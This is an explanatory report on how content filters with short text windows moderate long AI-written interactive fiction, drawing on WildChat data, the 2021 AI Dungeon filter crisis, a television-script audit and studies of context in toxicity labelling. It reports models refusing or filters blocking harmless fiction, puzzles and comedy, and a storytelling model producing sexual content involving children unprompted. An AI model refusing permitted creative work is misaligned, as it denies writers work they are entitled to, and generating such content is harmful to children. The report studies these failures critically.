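# Moderating long interactive fiction with filters that see only short passages

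## What does a filter see of a long interactive story?

Interactive fiction is a story built in turns. A player writes an action or a line of dialogue, and a person, a program or an AI model continues the story. The form is much older than today's chatbots. The text adventures of the 1970s and 1980s matched typed commands to scenes a programmer had written in advance, and tabletop role-playing games rely on a human referee. Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, now often narrate, both in dedicated games such as AI Dungeon and in general chatbots. The model that writes the continuation is the storytelling model, and each contribution from the player or the model is one turn.

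Companies that host these stories set a policy on what the stories may contain, and many enforce it partly with a filter (or guard model), a separate classifier that labels text as allowed or not allowed under the policy. The filter's window is the text it receives for one decision. A story can grow as long as a novel while the window holds a few hundred words. The filter may therefore reject a harmless passage that looks harmful without the story around it, or allow a prohibited one because the fact that makes it prohibited came up many turns earlier.

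### How much fiction people write with AI

The best public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. The institute offered free access to two OpenAI models and asked users for permission to publish their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found some form of fiction generation in 195,271 of the 573,453 English conversations, or 34%. A language model classified each conversation from its first three exchanges, and the researchers checked its labels against 300 conversations they had read themselves.

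Their definition of fiction was broad enough to include role-play, scripts and "what if" questions about television characters. Only 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting one conversation per user lowers fiction's share from a third to 7.1%. One third is a fair figure for the traffic that WildChat's filters had to handle, but it overstates the share of people who write fiction.

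The WildChat team ran two automatic filters over the same conversations and marked a conversation as toxic if either filter flagged any turn. Gupta and colleagues report that 35% of the fiction conversations were marked toxic. Their totals imply a rate of about 7% for everything else, so fiction makes up roughly 71% of all flagged conversations. Many of the flags on fiction may be correct under a strict policy, since 27% of the fiction is sexually explicit, but these counts can't be used to tell the correct flags from the false ones.

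### One turn, step by step

One example is a fantasy story about a city under siege, in which the player commands the defenders. The story runs to 300 turns of about 200 words each, or about 60,000 words in all. Each time the player writes a new order to the garrison, a service with a full set of safeguards goes through the same sequence of steps.

The player's text first goes to a filter. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a system in which custom guardrails work only at this point. If one is triggered, the request never reaches the storytelling model and the application gets an error message. The companion app Chai instead passed flagged prompts to a different model that it had trained to tell the user that the text was inappropriate, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

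If the input passes, the storytelling model receives it with as much of the earlier story as the service supplies, usually far more than the filter gets. The model then continues the story or refuses.

OpenAI lets developers request a continuation and the filter's scores for both input and output in a single call. The model generates its text whatever the scores are, so the application has to check them before it shows anything to the player. If the text is streamed, the scores arrive only after the last word, and the service must either hold the text back or show it unchecked. A refusal can also trigger the output filter, because it may discuss the content being refused.

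Filters differ in what they receive at this step. Llama Guard 4, Meta's open guard model, uses one set of instructions to check the player's messages and another to check the storytelling model's. To check an output, it must also be given the player's input as context, but the prompt template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* limits the verdict to the last message.

Some stories are reviewed later. OpenAI suggests sending flagged cases to human reviewers, and players' complaints can also prompt a review. Character.AI, which lets users chat with fictional characters, confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography between July and September 2025, according to eSafety. Some services skip parts of this sequence. In the same three months, Chub AI and Nomi did not check inputs and outputs across all the models they used, and Chai did not check outputs across all of its models. Nomi and Chub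 AI had no dedicated moderation staff.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A filter typically gives a passage a score between 0 and 1 for each category in the policy, such as violence or sexual content. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan describes OpenAI's scores as calibrated, meaning that they approximate the probability that a text violates the policy. If the scores are well calibrated, about three in ten passages that score 0.3 should be real violations.

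The threshold is the score at which the service acts. In an example from Mistral, the threshold is 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm. A text that scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm violates only the sexual content rule, and the guardrail blocks it. A lower threshold catches more prohibited text but also flags more innocent text.

Suppose that a filter checks 10,000 passages, of which 100 are truly prohibited:

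| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Allowed | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of prohibited passages that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of allowed passages that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Even at these rates, 198 of the 288 flags (69%) fall on allowed text, because there is so much more of it. At the same false alarm rate, a story of 300 turns with no prohibited passages would get about six false flags. If the service blocks on each one, it is over-blocking, which means stopping fiction that the policy allows.

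Accuracy alone doesn't show this. The filter in the table is right 97.9% of the time, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. The problem is worse in practice, because harmful text can be far rarer than one passage in a hundred. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI, and hateful threats in 0.017%.

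Developers often report AUPRC, a measure that takes rarity into account. It summarises the trade-off between recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) across all thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives its current filter 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.747 for advice on illicit acts and 0.637 for threatening harassment, the lowest of its 13 categories. OpenAI measured these scores on samples of public data when it released the model in 2024, so they are at best a rough guide to how the filter performs on a long fantasy story full of threats.

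### How much text current filters accept

Developers state their limits in bytes or in tokens, the units in which language models process text. Google Cloud counts about four characters per token. At six characters per word, including spaces, the siege story is about 360,000 characters long, or 90,000 tokens.

Inworld, which sells speech and language-model services to developers, has an especially tight limit. Its filter classifies only about 3 KB of text, roughly 500 words. Inworld's *Moderation* warns that the filter drops the rest and returns a normal verdict, with no sign that part of the text went unchecked. From a single long text, the filter takes the beginning and the end. From a chat, it takes only the last message by default. On a wider setting, it takes the first message and the latest turns, but "Messages in between are not checked", according to Inworld's *Create chat moderation*.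 From the siege, it would then get one early turn and the latest turn and a half.

Inworld advises developers who need complete coverage to split long text into pieces of about 3 KB and send them as separate inputs, which is called chunking. The siege story would make about 120 pieces, and every word would pass through the filter. But the filter would classify each piece independently, without the context of the others.

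Google's limit is far higher. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* introduces a screening service whose filters for harmful content take up to 65,536 tokens. When a longer text produces no match, the service reports that it skipped detection, which is more transparent than silently cutting the text. If the application sent the whole siege story at every turn, it would cross the limit at about turn 219. Google sets no token limit for text that it screens in real-time streaming mode. These limits have been rising. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* for July 2025 put the limit at 10,000 tokens for the filter that detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. That filter now also takes 65,536 tokens.

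The newest moderation model from Mistral (2026) has a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for the entire siege story. OpenAI's guide gives a size limit for images but none for text. OpenAI does limit the rate at which developers can submit text. Its *omni-moderation* page lists caps of 10,000 tokens a minute for the lowest tiers and 500,000 for the highest. The siege story has nine times as many tokens as the lowest tiers allow in a minute.

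### Why windows stay short

Some current filters could process the whole siege at once, so a short window is often the developer's choice. One reason is speed, because the player is waiting and a filter takes longer to check more text. Inworld recommends checking only the last message in real-time chat, and using a wider scope only for full safety audits by developers who can tolerate the delay.

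Cost is another reason to keep the window short. A service that resends the whole story at every turn pays to process the opening chapters 300 times. OpenRouter's *Meta* (2025), a marketplace listing for Llama Guard 4, gives a window of 163,840 tokens and a price of $0.18 per million input tokens. If the filter ran once per turn on everything written so far, it would process about 13.5 million tokens by the end of the siege, at a cost of $2.44. With a window of four turns, it would process about 360,000 tokens for six and a half cents. Both sums are negligible for one story, but on a service with 100,000 such stories a month, the bill would be about $244,000 for rereading the whole story each turn and $6,500 for the four-turn window. A service that could reuse its computation on the earlier text would pay less than $244,000.

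The third reason is how developers trained these models. For the first version of Llama Guard, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) took a collection of conversations, kept only the first human prompt from each, generated new responses, and had experts label the 13,997 pairs. They trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens and chose the smallest of three base models, partly because it would be cheaper to run. Markov and colleagues had earlier found that filters trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's real traffic. The public datasets were mostly short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the real traffic was much longer. A filter trained on short exchanges may accept a novel's worth of text and still handle it badly, and recall can fall as the window grows.

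Mistral says that what counts as undesirable depends heavily on context, so it trained its moderation model to classify the last message of a conversation in light of the earlier ones. The application determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

### What drops out of the window

A window of four turns holds about 800 words of the siege story, or 1.3% of it. It may well leave out the setting, facts about the characters, the story's established tone, and what the player has been trying to do for the past hundred turns. How much this matters depends on the passage.

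In passage A, the warlord outside the walls threatens to kill the city's envoy. The passage is harmless because the warlord is the villain, the player has been outwitting him since the opening, and the policy allows threats between characters. Markov and colleagues give a similar example of the limits of their own categories. They write that their labels would mark "I will kill you" as violence, although the sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. Some narration in the window might give the filter enough context to distinguish the warlord's threat from a player's, but bare first-person dialogue provides little.

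Some filters will flag passage A even with more context, because some categories cover depiction itself. OpenAI defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and its guide shows a still from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. Most pages of a siege story fit that definition. A filter that gives such a story a high score is working as designed, and the service has to decide what to do about it. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

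Passage B, at turn 210, is a romantic scene that the policy would allow between adults. The policy prohibits it because turn 12 gave one character's age as fifteen. The latest four turns don't mention age. To include turn 12, the window would have to reach back 198 turns, or about 40,000 words (60,000 tokens). Even that would work only if the whole story were in one conversation. Gupta and colleagues describe a WildChat user who kept reworking a story about the same characters in more than 30 conversations. For a user like that, the decisive fact may be in a chat from the week before.

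A filter that sees the fact must also be able to act on it. Inworld's classifier cannot distinguish sexual content that involves minors from other sexual content, and its field for the former is always false. On a service that permits adult romance, such a filter would give no separate warning about passage B even if turn 12 appeared directly above it.

In passage C, one of the city's engineers explains a technique to an apprentice, and the dialogue contains technical detail that would work outside the story. The policy prohibits such detail in any setting, so the correct label stays the same once the earlier story is known, unlike the labels of the context-dependent passages A and B. The four-turn window already contains the offending text. Reading sixty thousand words of convincing fantasy might even make the correct label harder to reach, because the detail could look like part of the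 setting. The earlier turns would still help a human reviewer decide what to do about the player, because they would show whether the player had spent fifty turns steering the engineer toward that explanation or had never asked for it.

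## How much legitimate fiction do filters block?

The best-documented case of over-blocking in interactive fiction is AI Dungeon. The Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019, and it had more than a million players six weeks later, according to Utah Business. In July 2020 Latitude moved the game to GPT-3, a much stronger OpenAI model. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI exempted Latitude.

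Latitude's early filters were crude. An optional safe mode removed continuations that contained certain words, and some players noticed that the erotic writing improved because the remaining text relied on analogy and euphemism. Other players complained that the model produced sexual content unprompted. It also sometimes included children in sexual scenes.

### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the crisis began. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed players prompting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it then asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that its own staff found such scenes in stories players had published, and that it raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then banned the content, and Latitude supported the ban. But Latitude says it had to choose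 between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's filters, which did not allow the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. It built its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling players. The next day it said the test covered only sexual content involving minors, and promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity. The filter stopped much more than that. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle was flagged right after the word "fuck". In another of this player's stories, the filter stopped the AI from mentioning the main character's children, even when she hugged them goodbye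 before work. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, said these flags were errors.

A longer window would not have prevented most of these errors. The word "laptop" comes directly after "8-year-old", and one paragraph is enough to show that a parent is leaving for work. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first filter as a blocklist, which can flag a word regardless of the context in its window. The case is therefore weak evidence about window length, though it is good evidence of what over-blocking does to players. Vice also found players' screenshots of prohibited passages that the filter had let through.

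### The dispute over private stories

Much of the anger was about Latitude's staff reviewing flagged stories, including private ones. The company said on Discord, a chat platform, that a reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked wrong, but might go on to the player's other stories if it looked right. Walton said that staff looked at stories only in "very few cases".

Players had just learned that a security flaw, since fixed, had made every story in the game accessible. The player who reported it downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April and analysed 188,000 of them. Of those, 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex.

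Some people who wrote such stories used the game as a kind of therapy. One man told Vice that he explored fantasies there that his wife did not share. Another player was working through experiences of child sexual abuse and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. This player compared the review policy to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". People like these lost a private place to write even if the filter never blocked anything they wrote.

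The first version of the filter also banned players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of the bans were wrong. Some banned players had not written the offending text, because the storytelling model could produce prohibited text on its own. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories that included unsafe material, and after removing that material it found more in the training data of OpenAI's base model.

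Within about three weeks, the game's rating on Google's app store had fallen from a peak of 4.8 to 2.6. The Discord server of a new rival, NovelAI, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days.

In August 2021, Latitude ended the manual review and announced a new arrangement with OpenAI in a statement that Techdirt quotes. Until then, an input that triggered OpenAI's filter had stopped play. The main change was that Latitude's own models would handle that input and the story would continue, though more slowly. Latitude also expected fewer incorrect flags.

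### What a flag does in AI Dungeon now

The current rules apply to what the AI writes. AI Dungeon promises in *How does content moderation work?* not to flag, suspend or ban players for anything they do in private, single-player stories. Its *What triggers the AI filter?* says the built-in filter is meant to be triggered only by content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.

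The game generates several possible continuations for each input. If one fails the filter, the game can deliver another, and the player sees a message only when none is acceptable. A second check depends on which of three settings the player chooses, roughly equivalent to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. The game sends the model's text to an outside company, Hive, for a safety score. If the score doesn't meet the player's threshold, the game supplies a different continuation or reports a problem. AI Dungeon says that Hive deletes the text immediately and does not train on it.

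Drawing several candidate continuations for each turn can greatly reduce over-blocking. Suppose the game draws four and the filter has a false alarm rate of 2%. If its errors on the four candidates were independent, it would wrongly reject all of them about once in six million turns. Real errors aren't independent, because all four candidates continue the same scene. In a battle so bloody that the filter rejects 60% of acceptable continuations, it would reject all four 13% of the time.

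The same method weakens the filter when the player is steering toward prohibited content. If all four candidates are prohibited, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, compared with 10% for a single candidate. To bring the risk back to 10%, the filter would need about 97% recall on each candidate. Generating four continuations also takes more computation than generating one. Over-blocking becomes harder to notice too, because a player who would have preferred a rejected continuation never sees it.

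The promises about privacy are hard to reconcile on human review. The moderation guide says that humans never review cases in which the AI hits its boundaries. But AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes a pop-up with a button that sends the story anonymously "for review" if a player thinks the filter has made a mistake. A 2026 AI Dungeon statement says staff read players' inputs only with permission for support, or when players submit them as feedback. These statements agree if pressing the button counts as submitting feedback, but a player might press it simply to get on with the story.

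### An audit of television scripts

AI Dungeon's players documented many false positives, but their screenshots can't show how often they happened. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the rate using television, which gave them a large body of popular fiction that already had age ratings. They took the first seasons of 100 widely watched American shows and collected 3,309 synopses of 1,392 episodes, ranging from one sentence to a scene-by-scene account. After replacing most of the characters' names, they asked two OpenAI models to write a script from each synopsis. They also found 81 real scripts, 77 of them for pilot episodes. They then ran all of this text through the version of OpenAI's moderation filter that was current in late 2023.

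| | Real scripts | GPT-3.5 scripts | GPT-4 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scripts | 81 | 6,618 | 3,309 |
| Average length in words | 11,728 | under 600 | under 600 |
| Filter runs per script | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged | 69.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% |

The filter flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG and 71% of those rated TV-14, even though OpenAI allowed users as young as 13. These two figures are rough, since only 81 scripts were split among the ratings. Among the generated scripts, the flag rate also rose with the age rating of the original episode.

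Violence was the main reason scripts were flagged. To compare categories, Mahomed and colleagues estimated the score at which each one produced a flag and divided its scores by that threshold. Violence still scored highest. Real scripts also scored high for sexual content and harassment, while the generated ones scored lower for sexual content, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid it. More than 45% of the GPT-3.5 scripts based on *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow* were flagged. With age rating and the other genres held constant, the fantasy label added about 12 percentage points to the chance of a flag, and horror added 22. Animation added 25, mainly because of harassment scores (the sample included *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*).

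When ChatGPT at the time detected a violation, it either showed an orange warning and left the text in place or showed a red notice and hid the text. The filter that the researchers could query returned scores and flags for each category, but not which of these responses a flag would have triggered, so the share of scripts that ChatGPT would have hidden may be well below 69%. Many of the flags were also correct under OpenAI's broad definition of violence. They lead to over-blocking when a service permits the violence of ordinary television but still stops a story at every flag.

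### Length and repetition

The real scripts were about 20 times as long as the generated ones, and they went through the filter three times as often. Both differences matter because the filter could give different scores to the same text. Mahomed and colleagues describe a script in their pilot test as flagged if any of its 20 runs produced a flag, and they appear to have counted the main results the same way. Under that rule, each extra run gives a script another chance to be flagged.

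Repetition can explain at most part of the gap. If the GPT-3.5 scripts had also gone through the filter 60 times, and every script had the same independent chance of a flag on each run, the share flagged at least once would rise from 18.6% to 46.1%. This is an upper limit because the scripts differ. Some are violent enough to be flagged nearly every time and are already in the 18.6%, while the mildest would pass however many times they were run. The true figure for 60 runs would be between 18.6% and 46.1%, still far short of 69.1%.

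Length alone could explain the difference in flag rates between real and generated scripts. An average real script holds about 20 passages the size of a generated script. If each passage had only a 5.6% chance of triggering a flag, independently of the others, 69% of the real scripts would contain at least one flagged passage. The real scripts could therefore have been much milder, page for page, than the generated ones. This calculation assumes that one bad passage is enough to flag a whole script. If the filter also gave weight to the harmless text around that passage, extra length would raise the chance of a flag by less, or might even lower it.

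The share flagged in the study depends heavily on whether scripts, episodes or shows are counted. Each episode had up to six GPT-3.5 scripts, and 46.6% of episodes had at least one flagged script, as did 96% of shows. A model working from a synopsis may also leave out scenes that would have been flagged. GPT-4's scripts from the longest synopses were flagged less often than the synopses themselves.

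A fair test would cut the real scripts into pieces of about 576 words, the average length of a generated script in the pilot test, and run each piece 20 times. Researchers probably can't do this with the same filter anymore, because OpenAI replaced it within weeks of the audit, and early tests of the new version showed major changes.

The 69% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a filter blocks a passage of legitimate fiction. It is more relevant to a service that stops a story at the first flag, because a single flag there prevents a long, ordinary story from reaching its end.

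### Newer filters, other mistakes

OpenAI has since changed its filter again, but the later audits do not repeat the television test. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) ran OpenAI's filter on Wikipedia content every week from July to September 2025, and the filter flagged 2.4% of it. Encyclopedia articles contain far less graphic violence than *Daredevil*, so the low rate does not show that the filter has become more tolerant of fiction. When the filter flagged articles on politically sensitive subjects in China, such as the one-child policy, the category was often violence.

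*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tested models on large bundles of short encyclopedia texts, also reports filters that rejected long prompts and behaved inconsistently. Z.ai, a Chinese provider, rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 texts, about 126,000 tokens. Moonshot, also Chinese, rejected bundles of 512 and 1,024. Smaller bundles passed on both services. The error message didn't identify which text was responsible, so the researchers repeatedly split Moonshot's rejected bundle and needed 105 requests to find the individual triggers. Moonshot's filter also let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. If a player sent an entire novel-length story at each turn, one paragraph from chapter two that triggered the filter could make every later turn fail.

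Some of the highest block rates of 2026 involve fiction with no violence or sex in it. For *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) generated 600 logic puzzles, most of them hidden in fictional documents such as letters, receipts and logbooks. The sample puzzle is a shipping record that involves crates, a harbour manifest and an unpaid fee. A content filter blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 puzzles (97.5%), and one more attempt failed for technical reasons. On the 14 that got through, the model recovered nearly all the facts. It could clearly do the task, which supports Eisner's reading that the filter was reacting to the input text.

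Filters blocked fewer puzzles for other Claude models: 206 for Fable 5, 176 for Opus 5 and 155 for Sonnet 5. Haiku 4.5 answered all 600. For Opus 5, filters blocked all 120 puzzles in formal notation but only 56 of the 480 written as prose.

Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, had a similar problem when they tested AI tools on interactive story design tasks. Claude Fable 5 would not complete four harmless prompts, which were labelled "violative cyber content" on repeated attempts. Two of the four asked for puzzles, one for a system of rules and one for a plot to fit an existing structure. OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers used as a judge, declined to rate two results from a puzzle task. Some blocked requests in the benchmark succeeded on a second try, and others succeeded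 once the prompt stated that the content was fictitious.

Both studies involve puzzles and formal rules. A filter trained to spot cyberattacks might block such fiction because it confuses a fictional lock or code with a real one, but neither study tests this. The results also don't give a rate of over-blocking for ordinary storytelling. They do show that over-blocking has spread beyond sex and violence, and that letting the filter see the entire prompt doesn't prevent it.

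Filters have blocked more on some newer models and less on others. The filter blocked nearly three times as many of Eisner's puzzles on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while Opus 5.5 answered 591, up from 424 for Opus 5. Moving to a newer model may therefore unblock a writer's story or block one that used to work.

### Filter blocks, refusals and their cost to writers

A filter block and a refusal by the storytelling model can look the same to a writer, but they have different causes and remedies. AI Dungeon tells players that a pop-up means the filter has acted, while a sentence in the story such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" comes from the model. For a model refusal, it advises players to try again and, if that fails, to add an instruction such as "You are a writing assistant".

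The television audit contains examples of both. Besides examining the filter's flags, Mahomed and colleagues searched the GPT-4 responses for typical phrases of refusal or concern about copyright and found them in 43 of 3,309. In 34 of the 43, the model produced a script anyway. In some cases it gave the script's length or copyright, rather than the content, as its reason for objecting. The search would have missed refusals worded differently, and it could not detect cases where the model wrote a tamer scene than the synopsis called for without saying so.

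Some refusals are unrelated to safety. One model in the GenAI4IDN tests refused to invent a character's childhood fear of bananas because it had no specific game to work from and avoided making things up. Koenitz and colleagues solved this by giving the model the role of a narrative designer. Such an instruction can change a model's response, but it may not affect a separate filter.

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops held in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Several objected that moderation came too early. Comedians normally write something tasteless and then decide whether to cut it, but the AI made that decision before there was a draft. One participant who wrote dark material reported that the model stopped helping, apparently because it took the jokes as a sign of suicidal intent.

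The refusals also affected some groups more than others. One participant asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion. Another found that the model would not write as an Asian woman but readily wrote as a white man. These reports come from 20 people using models that are now three years old, so they cannot show how common such refusals are today. Most of the cases also sound like refusals by the model rather than blocks by a filter, although the workshops did not separate the two.

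*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Zhu and Fan, 2026) notes that in earlier research, some writers found that refusals limited their exploration, while others found that they prompted a closer look at the text. The researchers then had a chatbot refuse harmless requests from 22 creative writers to see whether this would encourage them to rely less on AI. The writers' reactions depended on the stage of writing, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. One participant in the preliminary study would accept a refusal more easily if it came with "a reasonable reason". A bare error message from a filter gives no reason, so the writer cannot tell whether to change a word, a scene or the whole plot.

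### When the harm is grave

The best argument for accepting some over-blocking is that some prohibited passages do far more harm than others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the AI Dungeon case that moderation decisions are sometimes difficult, "but not this one". Latitude agreed about the content, as did many players who hated the filter. If a service treats a sexual story about a child as far worse than an interrupted adventure, it should be willing to interrupt many innocent adventures to stop one such story.

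Let *p* be the probability that a passage is prohibited, *M* the harm of missing a prohibited passage and *F* the harm of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a mistaken block, the service should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being prohibited. This policy would be sound even though 99 out of 100 blocks of passages right at that threshold would be mistakes.

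OpenAI's old filter seems to have followed a similar logic. Mahomed and colleagues worked out from its outputs that it flagged violence at a score of about 0.62, sexual content at 0.53, sexual content involving minors at 0.24, and instructions on self-harm at about 0.01. If the scores were true probabilities, that last threshold would imply treating a miss as roughly 70 to 110 times as bad as a false flag.

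This argument supports a low threshold for a few grave categories, but not flagging half of all TV-PG scripts, mostly for violence. It also assumes that accepting more false flags increases recall. A better filter could have allowed the eight-year-old laptop without missing any abusive stories. Players also worried that the list of grave categories would grow. One wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that it was hard to invest in a product whose rules could keep expanding.

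Even in the worst category of content, false flags can do serious harm. The AI Dungeon player who was working through childhood abuse was writing about the subject the filter was meant to catch, and felt that the new rules did nothing to protect victims. *F* was large for that player, and larger still when a flag could lead staff to read the story. *F* is much smaller when a flag only makes the game generate another continuation, so the same service can justify a much lower threshold.

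## How often does the surrounding text change the right label?

Showing a filter more of a story helps mainly when the earlier text changes the right label. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens in fiction. The closest evidence comes from online comments, which researchers have labelled both with and without the earlier messages.

### 250 comments from Wikipedia

For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They asked crowd workers which comments were toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. One group saw only the comment, while a separate group also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Each group gave three judgements per comment.

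Without context, the workers judged 11 of the 250 comments toxic (4.4%). With context, they judged 16 toxic (6.4%). Nine comments were judged toxic only with context and four only without it, so the label changed for 13 comments (5.2%). Sarcasm is one reason a comment can look worse in context. "Great argument!" reads as praise unless the reader knows that the previous comment included "you're inherently stupid".

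With only thirteen changes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. A larger sample supports the direction of the change. Workers who saw no context judged 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic, compared with 1.5% of another 10,000 for workers who saw context.

The researchers then used these 20,000 comments to train classifiers, some of which also received the previous comment. They tested all of them against labels from workers who had seen the context. Although context had changed people's judgements, it did not measurably improve the classifiers. Each result is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. BERT, a language model that many classifiers were built on at the time, scored 73.5% or 75.9% without the previous comment, depending on which labels it had learned from. Versions of BERT that received the previous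 comment scored between 73.3% and 74.6%. Google's Perspective filter rose from 79.3% to 81.9% with the previous comment, which was within the margin of error.

### Why rare cases are hard to see in a score

Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that comments whose label depends on context are too rare to matter in a test. A filter that perfectly reproduced the labels given without context would be right on 237 of the 250 comments, or 94.8%. On a random sample like this one, using context can therefore add at most 5.2 points of accuracy, and a real classifier would gain only part of that.

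Of the 16 comments that were toxic in context, only seven also looked toxic alone. A filter that saw no context and made no other mistakes would therefore have a recall of only 44%, even though its accuracy would be near 95%.

The rarity of context-dependent comments in the test only partly explains why the experiment found no benefit from context. The researchers' measure depends on how toxic comments rank, and more than half of the toxic comments in the small sample needed context. The shortage of toxic examples probably mattered more. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which left about 90 for training and 30 for each test. With so few, an improvement of two or three points would be hard to tell from chance, so the experiment does not show that context has no benefit.

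### Tweets usually look milder in context

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, made the same comparison with 8,018 tweets and found a difference in the opposite direction. Crowd workers labelled each tweet after reading the earlier tweets in its thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled it alone. Workers judged 10% of the tweets abusive in context and 18% abusive alone.

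| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 250 | 8,018 |
| Context shown | Previous comment and title | All available earlier tweets |
| Toxic or abusive when read alone | 11 | 1,472 |
| Toxic or abusive in context | 16 | 800 |
| Labels that changed | 13 (5.2%) | 1,070 (13.3%) |
| Best recall without context | 44% | 75% |
| Share of those flags that are correct | 64% | 41% |

The last two rows describe a filter that matches the no-context labels exactly. Its main failing would be missed toxicity on Wikipedia and false alarms on Twitter, where 871 of the 1,472 tweets it flagged would be harmless.

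Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label was 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet, but 0.39 when they also saw its context. For example, one user who wrote "I'm fucking hanging up now" was joining in another user's joke about a phone call. Wikipedia's editors write few comments that look abusive on their own, so there were few that context could show to be harmless.

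Context reduced abusive labels more in longer threads, but a single earlier tweet was enough for most of the reduction. Workers judged 12% of tweets abusive when they saw one earlier tweet, and 6% when they saw six or more. Part of that difference came from the tweets themselves, because workers who saw them without context judged 20% abusive in the shortest threads and 14% in the longest. Compared with those rates, context cut the number of abusive labels by 42% with one earlier tweet, 47% with two to five, and 56% with six or more.

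Some of the labels changed for reasons other than context. For *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), one author read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and concluded that 55% needed the context. In another 31%, the workers had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and the remaining 14% were unclear either way. By this one reader's count, about 7% of the full sample depended on context, not 13%. Nobody has checked the Wikipedia figure this way, and it might shrink too.

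### The gain sits in the sensitive cases

A third comparison measured how much each post's ratings depended on context. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 posts, each already rated by ten people without context, and had five new people rate each one alongside the previous post. They defined a post's sensitivity as the share of raters who found it toxic alone minus the share who found it toxic in context. One post asked whether the other person was revealing "innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw it alone, 70% found it toxic, but none of those who also saw the hostile remark about immigrants that it answered did.

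The share of raters calling a post toxic fell for about 24% of posts, rose for about 10% and stayed the same for 66%. Most of these shifts were too small to change the majority verdict, which stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. The 5.3% that changed is very close to the Wikipedia result, although comparing ten raters with five adds some noise.

Xenos and colleagues then ran Perspective on each post with and without the post before it. Across all 10,000 posts, context made no visible difference to Perspective's error. Among posts whose context sensitivity was at least 20 percentage points in either direction, the error was clearly smaller with context. But with or without context, the error was larger on posts that were more sensitive to it.

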